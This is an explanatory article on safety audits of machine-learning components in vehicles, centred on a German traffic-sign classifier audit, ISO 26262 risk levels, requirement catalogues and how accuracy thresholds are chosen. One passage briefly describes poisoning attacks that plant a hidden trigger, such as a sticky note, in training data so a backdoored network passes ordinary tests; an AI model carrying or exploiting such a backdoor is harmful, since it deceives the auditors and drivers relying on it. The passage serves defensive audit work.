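# Requirement-based safety audits of machine-learning components: thresholds, evidence and domain experts

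## What a requirement-based audit is and why machine learning complicates it

In a requirement-based audit, an auditor checks a product against a numbered list of requirements and passes or fails it on each one. Safety engineers have long examined brakes and control software this way. In the 2020s, authorities, manufacturers and testing companies began to extend the method to machine-learning components, such as an image classifier in a car. The behaviour of these components comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

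Few people have published a complete audit of such a component, from requirement to verdict. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Germany, in which the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, the national cybersecurity authority), the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT audited a traffic-sign classifier. The same team trained the classifier, picked the requirements and gave the verdicts, so the work demonstrates a method and is not an independent audit of a product on sale.

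### The classifier and the auditor's question

The classifier is part of a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver which signs currently apply. A forward-facing camera records the road, a detector finds the signs and cuts them out of the image, and the classifier assigns each cut-out to one of 43 kinds of German sign. The audit covered only this last stage. The team trained ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network with eighteen layers, as the classifier on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of labelled photographs.

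During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on the training data. A network can achieve this by fitting peculiarities of those photographs, so developers measure its performance on separate test data not used in training. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test pictures classified correctly. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a BSI presentation (von Twickel, 2023), reported that the sign classifier had an accuracy above 99% on ordinary test pictures.

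That figure is an average over all 43 classes. If stop signs made up one picture in two hundred, a classifier could misread every one and still reach 99.5%. The figure also applies only to pictures like those in the test set, and a car will encounter others. Engineers call the conditions a system is intended for, such as roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system intended only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Performance drops in parts of the domain that the training data cover poorly. Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed that their car would drive in Germany, where heavy rain is common, so rain lies inside the domain and a result from clear weather is not enough evidence.

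The auditor therefore has to judge whether there is enough evidence that the classifier is good enough for this use, in these conditions. Tests provide only part of that evidence, such as how many signs the classifier named correctly in given conditions. The evidence is enough if the test results, along with documents and other evidence, meet criteria that somebody has set. In simulated heavy rain, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 79%, which counted as a fail because the team had set the threshold, the value a result must reach, at 90%. With a threshold of 75%, the same result would have been a pass.

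*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise concludes that tools for testing robustness are not sufficient for an audit. An auditor must also be able to trace each finding back to its evidence and test conditions, and must state where evidence or access was lacking. The paper recommends that standards define how a developer must substantiate a robustness claim but leave the choice of test, metric and threshold open. This makes a standard usable for many kinds of system, but it also gives considerable power to whoever makes those choices, as the rain figure shows.

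### Why nobody can check a learned classifier line by line

Ordinary software starts from a specification that an auditor can trace to the code. Suppose the dashboard must warn the driver when the car exceeds the recognised speed limit by more than 5 km/h. A programmer writes a comparison, and the auditor finds that line and confirms that it works with a few tests on either side of the threshold. The National Academies list the usual methods: analysing the code both without running it and while it runs, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and model checking, which systematically searches the states a program can reach for one that violates a stated property.

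These tools are of limited use for the sign classifier. An auditor can read its program code, which is short and conventional, but no line of it concerns stop signs. The code only describes how to combine about eleven million numbers that training produced.

Nobody could write the missing specification by hand, either. A stop sign is red and octagonal, but at dusk, half behind a branch or under snow, its pixels may have little in common with those of a clean sign at noon. The National Academies remark that engineers do not even know how to specify that an image contains a car. In practice, labelled data replace the specification by giving the correct answer for each example, such as "stop" for a particular photograph. Such a specification always has gaps. A colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so about 10^7398 different pictures are possible,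 while a benchmark holds some tens of thousands.

For inputs that lie between those examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the system's answers will also lie between its answers to the examples. This assumption sometimes fails. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to identify bears mainly by the snow in the background. Such a system would score well on test photographs that also tended to show bears in snow.

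Formal methods can prove that pixel changes below a certain size will not alter a network's answer, but they cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. According to the National Academies, verification therefore has to rely on tests that measure how well the data cover the operational domain, estimate error rates, and look for learning failures such as the one in the snow example.

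Machine learning differs from ordinary software partly in degree. Hand-written specifications also have gaps, and no one tests every possible input to a braking controller. But an auditor who has read the controller's code can reason about how it will handle untested inputs, and cannot do the same from eleven million trained numbers.

Requirements for a learned component therefore concern what an auditor can examine, namely its measured performance and the data and process used to develop it. Von Twickel listed the huge input space, the opacity of the network and its dependence on training data as reasons for considering the whole life cycle, since a fault can enter long before testing. BSI has a particular interest in this as a security authority. Its web page *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes poisoning attacks, in which an attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures with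 a hidden trigger, such as a yellow sticky note, to the training data. The resulting network works normally on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

### Risk classes in ISO 26262

How strict an audit should be depends on what can go wrong. To grade this risk, the German project borrowed a scale from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The standard sorts hazards into automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. In Alagarswamy and colleagues' summary, the level depends on three factors: how likely people are to be in the hazardous situation (exposure), how well they can still avert the harm (controllability), and how badly it could injure them (severity).

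A sign assistant might read a 60 km/h sign as 120. Exposure is high, because drivers pass speed limit signs on almost every journey, and a crash at twice the permitted speed could be severe. Controllability depends on how the car uses the reading. If the assistant only shows "120" on the dashboard, the driver can look at the road and ignore it, but if an automated driving system uses the reading to regulate the car's speed, the driver has to notice the error and step in.

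Alagarswamy and colleagues made the same distinction. They treated the assistant as a display that cannot take control of the vehicle, but reasoned that it "might be classified as ASIL A" if it were one of several inputs to a system that adjusts speed within a certain range. This was a working assumption for the demonstration, made without a full hazard analysis. The level depends on the hazard and the function, so the same network could be assigned a higher one in a car that relied on it more.

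ISO 26262 attaches recommendations to each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The project did the same with its own requirements, so an auditor who knows the level can select the relevant ones. For the sign classifier, the team selected from the requirements that the catalogue marks "highly recommended" at ASIL A. ISO 26262 provided the levels but contained little about learned components. Von Twickel placed it among the important automotive rules that largely lacked AI-specific features.

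### The BSI project and its three steps

BSI commissioned the project, called AIMobilityAuditPrep, and ZF's AI Lab in Saarbrücken carried it out with TÜViT, a security-testing company in the TÜV Nord group. Hammerschmidt, in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, reported at the launch that the partners would first prepare requirements, methods and tools, then try them on two use cases in a second project, and eventually turn the findings into a modular technical guideline. Silke Bargstädt-Franke, a department head at BSI, said it chose an industrial partner because nobody could develop testing standards for this technology on paper. The work took twelve months, according to B2B Cyber Security, and BSI's page *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) dates the final results to 15 December 2022. The conference paper followed in 2023.

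The team's main product was a catalogue of 50 generic requirements, derived largely from existing safety and security standards. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Some apply to the entire vehicle system and others only to the AI subsystem. The team also wrote a software toolbox for running the tests.

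To try out the catalogue, Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten driving functions on five criteria: relevance to safety, complexity, how easily someone could attack the AI component, the resources needed to build an example, and how far the results would apply to other functions. They ruled out route planning because it had no direct bearing on safety and no realistic attack. They also ruled out driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour, because attacks on them seemed unrealistic or very difficult. Collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation needed models that were too large and had too few public datasets. That left lane keeping, the detection of road users and the traffic-sign assistant. The team rated the first two as more relevant to safety but chose the third because it was simpler, so they could test more requirements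 with the resources they had. This was a sensible starting point, but it means that the best-documented audit concerns one of the easier components in a car, and success would not show that the method works for collision avoidance.

The audit follows three steps for each requirement. First, the auditor chooses the parameters, meaning anything the requirement leaves open, and justifies the choice. Where necessary, domain experts, who know the setting in which the component will work, help with this step. The auditor then describes the audit procedure and finally gives a verdict.

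Requirement 7 in the catalogue, for example, is that "the performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error". To make this testable, the team had to decide that performance meant accuracy, that the worst case was heavy rain, and that accuracy had to exceed 90%. The procedure was then to run the classifier on rainy pictures of all the sign classes, using only pictures that had not been used in training, and compare its accuracy with the 90% threshold. Requirement 30, that the training, test and evaluation datasets be independent of each other, has no parameters to set, so the auditor goes straight to the documentation, the code and the data.

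These two requirements illustrate the two kinds of check. In a quantitative check, which the project calls "metric-based", the auditor measures the component's behaviour and compares the result with a threshold. In an evidence-based check, the auditor inspects documents, code and data and judges whether they show that the requirement is met. Some requirements call for both.

### The follow-up project and the technical guideline

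A second project, AIMobilityAudit, involved the same three partners and was due to run until September 2024. According to B2B Cyber Security, the project aimed to produce concrete test criteria and recommendations that could be used in safety tests for motor vehicles. In June 2023, with the project under way, von Twickel listed more complex example systems, trials on industry-grade systems, tests of current defences and a technical guideline for homologation, the official approval a vehicle needs before it goes on the road.

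On 20 January 2025, BSI (2025) submitted a document on its technical guideline "Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in ..." to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international work on vehicle regulations. A companion document has the same title and date. The guideline very probably came out of AIMobilityAudit, because the subject matches the project's aims and the date is four months after its planned end, although its name does not appear in the catalogue entries. In September 2025, BSI's page on automated driving listed the first project's documents as "a first step" towards a guideline, but listed none from the second.

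The guideline is not a vehicle regulation. UNECE's Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles listed it under an agenda item for exchanging views on artificial intelligence. A year later, in January 2026, the informal group on the subject was still working on terms, definitions and a collection of use cases, according to its status report to the working party. That month, Canada's representative cautioned experts against regarding regulation as mature.

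Other bodies are working to close the same gap. In July 2026 BSI published a draft of A5, a general framework for auditing AI systems, and invited comments until the end of August, according to *A5* (2026) by the consultancy usd. China has begun to lead work with US experts on an international standard for AI safety in cars, the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the standard should make general principles measurable. Li's example was a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of automated driving, which engineers would have to divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

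## From safety standards to a numbered list of requirements

Alagarswamy and colleagues based their catalogue of 50 requirements on existing safety and security standards for cars. They selected the parts relevant to AI and reworded or extended those that did not fit learned components. Three requirements illustrate this process: Req. 7 on the worst-case error, Req. 30 on independent datasets and Req. 33 on explaining the network's decisions.

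### What ISO 26262 recommends

Much of ISO 26262 consists of tables that rate methods at each ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reproduces a table on how software should handle errors. Graceful degradation, in which a failing system prioritizes the functions most important for safety, is rated "+" at ASIL A and B and "++" at C and D. Running independent copies of the software in parallel, which costs more, is rated "++" only at D.

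Part 4 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), allows engineers to replace a recommended method with one that is not in the table if they explain why the replacement satisfies the underlying requirement.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the recommended methods remain usable for machine learning. They examined Part 6, on software, which listed 83 methods in its 2011 edition, and scored two groups: verification, which compares each stage of the design with the specification from the stage before, and testing. A recommended method counts as 1 and a highly recommended one as 2. The score for an ASIL is the weight of the usable methods divided by the weight of all the methods in the group:

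S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the ASIL, *m* runs through the methods, *R* is the weight, and *C* is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

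The sign classifier has neither a full specification nor an interpretable implementation, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, can still apply. These scores count recommendations and do not measure how much safety each method adds. Still, they suggest that the BSI project could not have copied the tables unchanged.

### Where the three requirements came from

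Req. 7 comes from a recommendation to test the system against worst-case errors. Von Twickel listed the ISO 26262 methods behind that recommendation. They include fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system reacts, and error guessing, in which they pick inputs they expect to cause problems. The others are stress tests, tests based on field experience, and tests of robustness and resistance to interference.

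The original entries are kinds of test to carry out, while Req. 7 is a condition on the result. Alagarswamy and colleagues also specified that the worst case can be bad weather, poor lighting or an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to a picture so that the network misreads it. The sign classifier failed against such an attack, as it had in the rain.

This takes Req. 7 beyond the usual scope of ISO 26262. The standard covers hazards from malfunctions and, as ISO states in the scope of Part 4, excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. When the classifier misreads a wet sign, the camera may be working and the network may be computing exactly what it was trained to compute. Salay and Czarnecki assign such limitations of sensors and algorithms to a different standard, which became ISO 21448. The project therefore applied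 test methods from ISO 26262 to a problem that falls largely under ISO 21448.

The sources Von Twickel listed for Req. 33 include tests based on the system's requirements and the back-to-back test, which ISO 26262 recommends. In conventional car software, engineers often build an executable model of the design before they write or generate the code, and the back-to-back test checks that the model and the code behave alike. Reactive Systems' *Use Cases*, from the manual for a commercial testing tool, describes three steps: generate a set of test inputs from the model, run them on the code, and flag every difference in behaviour.

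A sign classifier has no such design model. Developers use "the model" to mean the trained network itself, and nobody has a separate program that computes the right answer for every picture. The team therefore changed the comparison. Under Req. 33, someone must explain the network's decisions so that an auditor can compare them with how the engineers expected the system to work. For the sign classifier, that expectation was a single sentence saying that the decision should depend on the figure on the sign, its colours or its shape.

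This is a much weaker comparison than the original. A back-to-back test can reveal any difference in output on the inputs tested, while an explanation shows roughly what influenced a decision, and the auditor must judge whether that is acceptable. The original test is also still useful because developers often convert a trained network before installing it in a car, for instance by rounding its numbers to save memory. A back-to-back test could show whether the converted version still gives the same answers, but the wording of Req. 33 does not cover that step.

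Von Twickel listed Req. 30, which requires separate data sets, as new. A standard written for conventional software had no reason to include it, because such software does not learn from examples. The requirement covers three sets because developers usually need a third, besides the training and test data, to compare versions of the network during development.

In von Twickel's slides of June 2023, the requirements on datasets and explanations are numbered 30 and 33 on one slide and 14 and 32 on another, probably because the team had renumbered the list. A citation by number is therefore ambiguous unless it also gives the version of the catalogue.

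### What the catalogue records about each requirement

Alagarswamy and colleagues gave each requirement a set of attributes. One is whether it applies to the entire vehicle system or only to the AI subsystem, a distinction they made because testers evaluate the parts again at each stage of assembly during vehicle approval. Another is the mark for each ASIL. The rest concern the work involved: how easily the requirement applies to different driving functions, how much effort it takes to make it concrete for each one (which the project calls "concretization"), how testable it is, and what type of check it needs. The entries for the three examples follow.

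| | Req. 7: worst-case error | Req. 30: independent datasets | Req. 33: explained decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | entire system | AI subsystem | AI subsystem |
| Mark at ASIL A, B, C and D | ++ at all four | ++ at all four | ++ at all four |
| Applicability | complex | simple | complex |
| Concretization | major | minor | minor |
| Testability | high | high | medium |
| Type of check | quantitative | evidence-based | quantitative and evidence-based |

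The conference paper gives no criteria for assigning these grades, and one is hard to understand. The paper grades Req. 33 "minor" for concretization, even though someone has to choose an explanation method and specify what the decisions should depend on. The sentence about figures, colours and shapes would be useless for lane keeping, so an auditor would have to write a new one.

The first row also affects how to interpret the result, because Req. 7 applies to the entire system, but the team tested only the classifier, on pictures that already showed a sign. In real rain, the detector might miss the sign, and then the classifier would never receive a picture. But a complete system could also combine several pictures of the same sign as the car approaches and correct a single misreading. The verdict on the classifier could therefore be too lenient or too strict for the assistant as a whole.

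Alagarswamy and colleagues wrongly explain the third mark, "o", as "not recommended". According to ISO, it means that there is no recommendation for or against the method, and Salay and Czarnecki explain it the same way. An auditor who reads "o" as advice against a check might leave out a useful one. The three published examples have no "o", so the mistake does not affect their verdicts.

### How the risk class selects requirements

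Once auditors know the ASIL of a driving function, they can use the marks to narrow down the catalogue. For the sign assistant, the team considered only the requirements marked "++", a narrower selection than ISO 26262 would require in some of its own tables. Where a table lists methods to be used together rather than as alternatives, engineers must apply both the highly recommended and the recommended ones unless they can justify leaving some out.

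The published examples are a weak test of how well this selection works, because all three requirements have a "++" at every level and an auditor would select them for any function with an ASIL. The marks also show only whether a requirement applies, not how strict it is at each level. Req. 7 has the same wording for a display at ASIL A as for automatic steering at ASIL D, so any difference in strictness has to come from the threshold.

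Later standards have not filled this gap. ISO has published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, but according to CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, it does not define how AI systems should meet the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which covers analyses based on ASILs, has been due for revision since July 2024.

Choosing traffic signs over lane keeping and road-user detection also limited what the team could learn about the selection. The team rated how far the results would carry over to other functions as medium for all three, so this did not affect the choice. The sign assistant was simple to audit and needed few resources. Lane keeping was of medium complexity and road-user detection was complex, and both needed medium resources. Attacks were simple to carry out on the sign assistant and lane keeping, and somewhat harder on road-user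 detection.

These ratings made the sign assistant the easiest of the three to test, but a test at ASIL A cannot show whether the catalogue includes the right additional checks for ASIL C or D. Lane keeping, which steers the car, would probably have been better for that.

### Two other catalogues

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing a catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019, and has used it to audit AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. It is broader than the German catalogue, which left out fairness and privacy, and it is not specific to cars. The functional requirements fill thirteen chapters that follow a system from the first idea to operation. For each chapter, the paper reports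 mistakes that auditors have found in practice, and the table gives one of them.

| Chapter | A typical finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Simple rules written by experts could have solved the task |
| 2. Quality and risk | Developers did not properly consider what happens when a prediction is wrong |
| 3. Application domain | All data come from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but customers will use the system across Europe |
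| 4. Data collection | Developers simulated operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting pictures in them |
| 5. Data analysis | The dataset contains many duplicates |
| 6. Data pre-processing | Images from one video are in both the training and the test data |
| 7. Model development | The test set is too small for confident conclusions |
| 8. Quantitative inspection | Statistical tests are missing or rest on wrong assumptions |
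| 9. Qualitative inspection | Developers looked at the cases that met their expectations and overlooked the poor ones |
| 10. Explainability | Developers trusted a model too much because an explanation showed it focusing on the centre of the object |
| 11. Operation | Nobody noticed that the incoming data had changed |
| 12. Failure handling | The system keeps no log of when its fallback took over |
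| 13. Documentation | Documents have no change history |

Given some of these findings, an auditor from TÜV AUSTRIA might have questioned two decisions in the German project. The BSI team simulated heavy rain with an image filter, and it passed the classifier on Req. 33 because explanations showed that the centre of the picture mattered most. Listing past mistakes beside the requirements helps auditors check them. It is easy to agree that "the datasets shall be independent", but an auditor who has read about the video images knows what to look for.

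The Austrian catalogue does not prescribe a single accuracy for all systems either. Some of its requirements are qualitative, such as whether a person can intervene in time. For the measurable ones, developers must derive minimum values from the system's purpose, legal obligations and a risk analysis. To show that the system reaches those values, they must define the application domain precisely, independently sample test cases from it, and apply a statistical test.

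BSI has also written a catalogue for another industry, the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025). Alongside its criteria, it suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks, and describes a process for applying them. The consultancy d-fine counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including robustness, traceability and fairness. According to iason, another consultancy, the audit begins with a questionnaire about the system, and the auditor uses the answers to tailor the rest. Institutions can use the catalogue to audit themselves or bring in an external auditor.

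The questionnaire serves the same purpose as the ASIL in the car catalogue, but it can account for several characteristics of a system, while the ASIL reduces everything to one of four letters. The ASIL's advantage is that carmakers already follow an established procedure to determine it, and two companies that do the hazard analysis properly should reach similar levels.

### How much a catalogue should fix

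None of these catalogues sets one accuracy threshold for every system, because 90% accuracy could be plenty for a display but far too low for an emergency brake. The relevant operating conditions also differ between systems, and heavy rain, for example, is irrelevant to credit scoring. A catalogue that fixed more of these details would suit fewer systems and go out of date sooner.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), by Joshua Owotogbe and colleagues, compiles "meta-requirements", which are requirements for the audit method rather than the audited system. The researchers searched the literature, selected 74 studies from 2,890 records, and drafted 43 meta-requirements from them. They then asked people who work with AI to rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 5,504 ratings from 128 valid responses, 81.2% were a 4 or a 5,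 about 13% were neutral and about 6% were negative. Respondents also wrote 586 usable comments, which led the researchers to reword many of the items and add a 44th, on components from outside suppliers.

The survey only modestly supports the researchers' advice against mandating a single test, metric or threshold. Of the 1,720 people invited, 8.3% responded. About four in five respondents had no more than three years of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. Agreeing with 43 sensible-sounding statements is also easy when it has no consequences for the respondent, and the researchers have not yet tried the list in a real audit.

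The respondents supported both standardisation and adaptation to the application. One of the 43 items calls for standardised metrics where they exist, so that results are comparable between systems and audits. Others call for tests, measures and pass criteria that suit the particular application. Agreement was 79% for the group of items on standards and governance, 83% for adaptable audits and 84% for configurable tools, but respondents did not have to choose between them. One respondent asked for a balance between standardisation and flexibility, which is sensible but does not settle where the balance should be.

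Leaving every test parameter open makes audit results hard to compare. Suppose two suppliers each sell a sign classifier that has passed Req. 7. One auditor tested with light rain and required 90% accuracy over all signs together, while the other tested with heavy rain and required 90% for each kind of sign. A carmaker who sees only the two passes cannot tell which classifier is better in the rain, or even whether the first would have passed the second test. Suppliers would also have a reason to look for the auditor with the easiest parameters. Publishing the parameters would at least show the carmaker that the tests differed, but it would not make the results comparable.

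A workable compromise is to specify little in the general catalogue and more in a supplement for each kind of product. BSI appears to be moving in this direction. Von Twickel's plans included a modular catalogue with instructions for adapting it to particular uses, separate guidelines for individual industries, and shared data, driving scenarios and simulations to make audits comparable. The first published criteria of A5, BSI's draft framework of July 2026, form a basic module that, according to usd, does not depend on the technology or the application.

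For traffic signs in Germany, a supplement could specify a metric, a default threshold and a common set of pictures taken in measured rainfall. An auditor could depart from any of these after giving a reason, just as engineers can replace a recommended method under ISO 26262. The main danger is that suppliers would train their classifiers to pass the common test without making them work any better in other rain. Whoever maintains the pictures would therefore have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

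## Choosing the parameters and the threshold

An auditor cannot test Req. 7 as written because it doesn't give a number for "the allowed worst-case error". According to Alagarswamy and colleagues, the auditor has to specify both the performance and the allowed worst-case error. Specifying the error involves three separate choices, so a test needs at least four parameters.

| Parameter | Choice for the sign classifier | Reason given |
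|---|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy | None |
| Threshold | Above 90% | Still reliable enough for an assistance system |
| Condition | Heavy rain | Common in Germany |
| Severity | The heavy-rain filter in Albumentations, an image-processing library | None |

The team presents these choices as an example. In a real audit, domain experts would have to justify them, and the required accuracy could change with the operational design domain, the level of automation and any other safeguards in the car. The team is right to be cautious, because the reason given for 90% does little more than assert that 90% is enough. At that threshold, the assistant could misread almost one sign in ten during heavy rain. Whether that is acceptable depends on what drivers do when the display is wrong, which the project did not study.

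Whether a component passes can depend as much on the severity of the test as on the threshold. The classifier scored 79% in one simulated downpour, but it might have scored above 90% in lighter rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues want domain experts to assess the strength and structure of the simulated drops, but they publish no values for either. They do specify the strength of the adversarial attack, using a "perturbation budget" of 0.3 to limit the change to each picture. Accuracy fell to about 21%. They applied the same 90% threshold to both tests, but the two may well need different thresholds because attacks are rare and deliberate, while rain is common and accidental.

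### What accuracy leaves out

The rain test used 2,580 pictures, an average of exactly 60 for each of the 43 kinds of sign. If the team divided them evenly, a classifier could misread every picture of four kinds of sign, including the stop sign, and still pass with 90.7% accuracy.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but reading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than reading it as 30. This example comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS also warns that a system can meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways if developers rely too heavily on one measure.

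Schweighofer and colleagues list using accuracy without precision and recall among the typical mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors find. For stop signs, recall is the share of stop signs that the classifier recognises, and precision is the share of its "stop" answers that are correct. Limits on both would catch the classifier that misreads every stop sign. They would not solve the speed-limit problem, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 lowers recall for that sign as much as misreading it as 70. An auditor therefore needs a separate limit on how often the classifier reads a speed limit as a higher one.

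### Working back from the braking distance

Engineers can try to derive a threshold from what the whole vehicle has to do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) does this for a self-driving car that must stop when someone is on a pedestrian crossing. It assumes a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, and concludes that the car must recognise pedestrians from 50 metres away.

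Those figures give a braking distance of 25 metres, since the car stops after three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The extra 25 metres would give the system a second and a half to react, so the limit may be sensible, but the published reasoning does not lead to it. An auditor can spot the gap because the assumptions are published.

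Other limits in the same study come from judgement. The detector must place a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, which Gauerhof and colleagues considered a sufficient safety margin. It must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five consecutive pictures, because the next component ignores changes that last for a single picture. The researchers could not test this second limit because they had no software for tracking a pedestrian across pictures. They instead measured the miss rate on single pictures, which was 29%, but they had set no limit for it.

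### SMIRK: from emergency braking to detection limits

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts many of these requirements for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The system as a whole must start braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

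SMIRK can violate this in two ways. It can miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The pedestrian detector therefore needs one limit on misses and another on false alarms. The detector has to work whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in that time, which is consistent with the 80 metres in the requirements.

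The table gives three of the limits and the results on simulated pictures that the developers had not used.

| Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a pedestrian in at least 93% of pictures, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses a pedestrian in at most 7% of pictures, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per picture, within 80 m | 0.21% (fail) | 0.015% |

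The distances are based on speed and time, but the percentages are not. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from the AMLAS guidance, which uses it to illustrate what a requirement might look like and does not derive it. They write that they validated it in a feasibility study and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector can reach 93% and that a simulated car then brakes in time, but not that 93% is safe on a road or that 92% would be unsafe. The other two limits draw on earlier research. The hazard analysis explains that false positives need the stricter limit because the driver can do little about ghost braking, but not why that limit is 70 times stricter.

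The metrics also need a close look. Borg and colleagues specified the 93% as accuracy, but calculated it by dividing the number of pedestrians found by the total number of pictures, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. They also counted a false positive whenever the detector's box around a pedestrian overlapped too little with the correct box. Some of the false positives were therefore distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

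Adding the anomaly detector brought the false positives under the limit, but the detector also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The component still passed because its miss rate had been far below the 7% limit.

The average also obscured a high miss rate for pedestrians who were partly outside the picture because they were just entering or leaving it. The complete component missed 226 of these 1,031 pedestrians, or 22%. These pictures made up only half a percent of the test data, so they hardly affected the overall result. The component would have failed if this group had had a separate limit of 7%.

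In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely slowed the car. SMIRK still satisfied its top requirement, which covers when to start braking but does not require the car to stop in time.

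### Lane centring: from a sideways error to an accuracy

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, carry the derivation further, although they do not test a model. Their example is a car 1.8 metres wide that keeps itself in the centre of a 3.7-metre highway lane at about 112 km/h. A network finds the lane markings in each camera picture, another component uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The requirements follow in three steps:

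1. The probability that the car leaves the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 pictures in a row. The permitted probability of this failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
3. The network must find lane markings with an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

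The second step is mostly geometry. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, and the 0.66-metre figure also reflects the curve of the road. The third step is harder because it requires converting a run of 143 bad pictures into an error rate for a single picture.

If errors were independent of each other, even a terrible network would almost never be wrong 143 times in a row. With an error rate of 86%, the probability would still be only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit that Shahbeigi and colleagues use in this calculation. But a worn marking that confuses the network in one picture will probably confuse it in the next one too. They therefore assume that errors become more likely as a sequence continues, by a factor of 1.05 per picture. They do not print the formula, but the following one reproduces their result, with *p* as the probability of an error in the first picture:

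p · (1.05 p) · (1.05² p) · … · (1.05¹⁴² p) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Solving this gives *p* < 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

The required accuracy depends almost entirely on the factor of 1.05, for which the paper offers no evidence. With a factor of 1.03, it would drop to 0.894. The formula also becomes invalid about halfway through the sequence, when the growing "probability" exceeds 1, which makes the requirement stricter than the underlying assumption implies.

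Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the calculated figure from 0.973 to 0.889 after weighing it against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. Other parts of the car may well compensate for some errors, but the paper does not show how much of this increase they offset. The limits on recall and precision still assume a total error rate of at most 2.7%.

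Using validation results is the more serious problem, because the performance a network achieves then helps justify the performance it must achieve. Risk estimates can easily become circular this way. Engineers need an error rate to estimate the risk, so they take one from tests of the component and then use that estimate to argue that the error rate is acceptable.

Even so, a flawed derivation is more useful to an auditor than a number given without one. Anyone who doubts the factor of 1.05 can replace it and recalculate, which is impossible with the 90% for the sign classifier.

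### What people can still recognise

Road signs are made for people to read, so an auditor could also ask how much rain a person can read them through. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into requirements that a program can check. A change to a picture that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the component's decisions.

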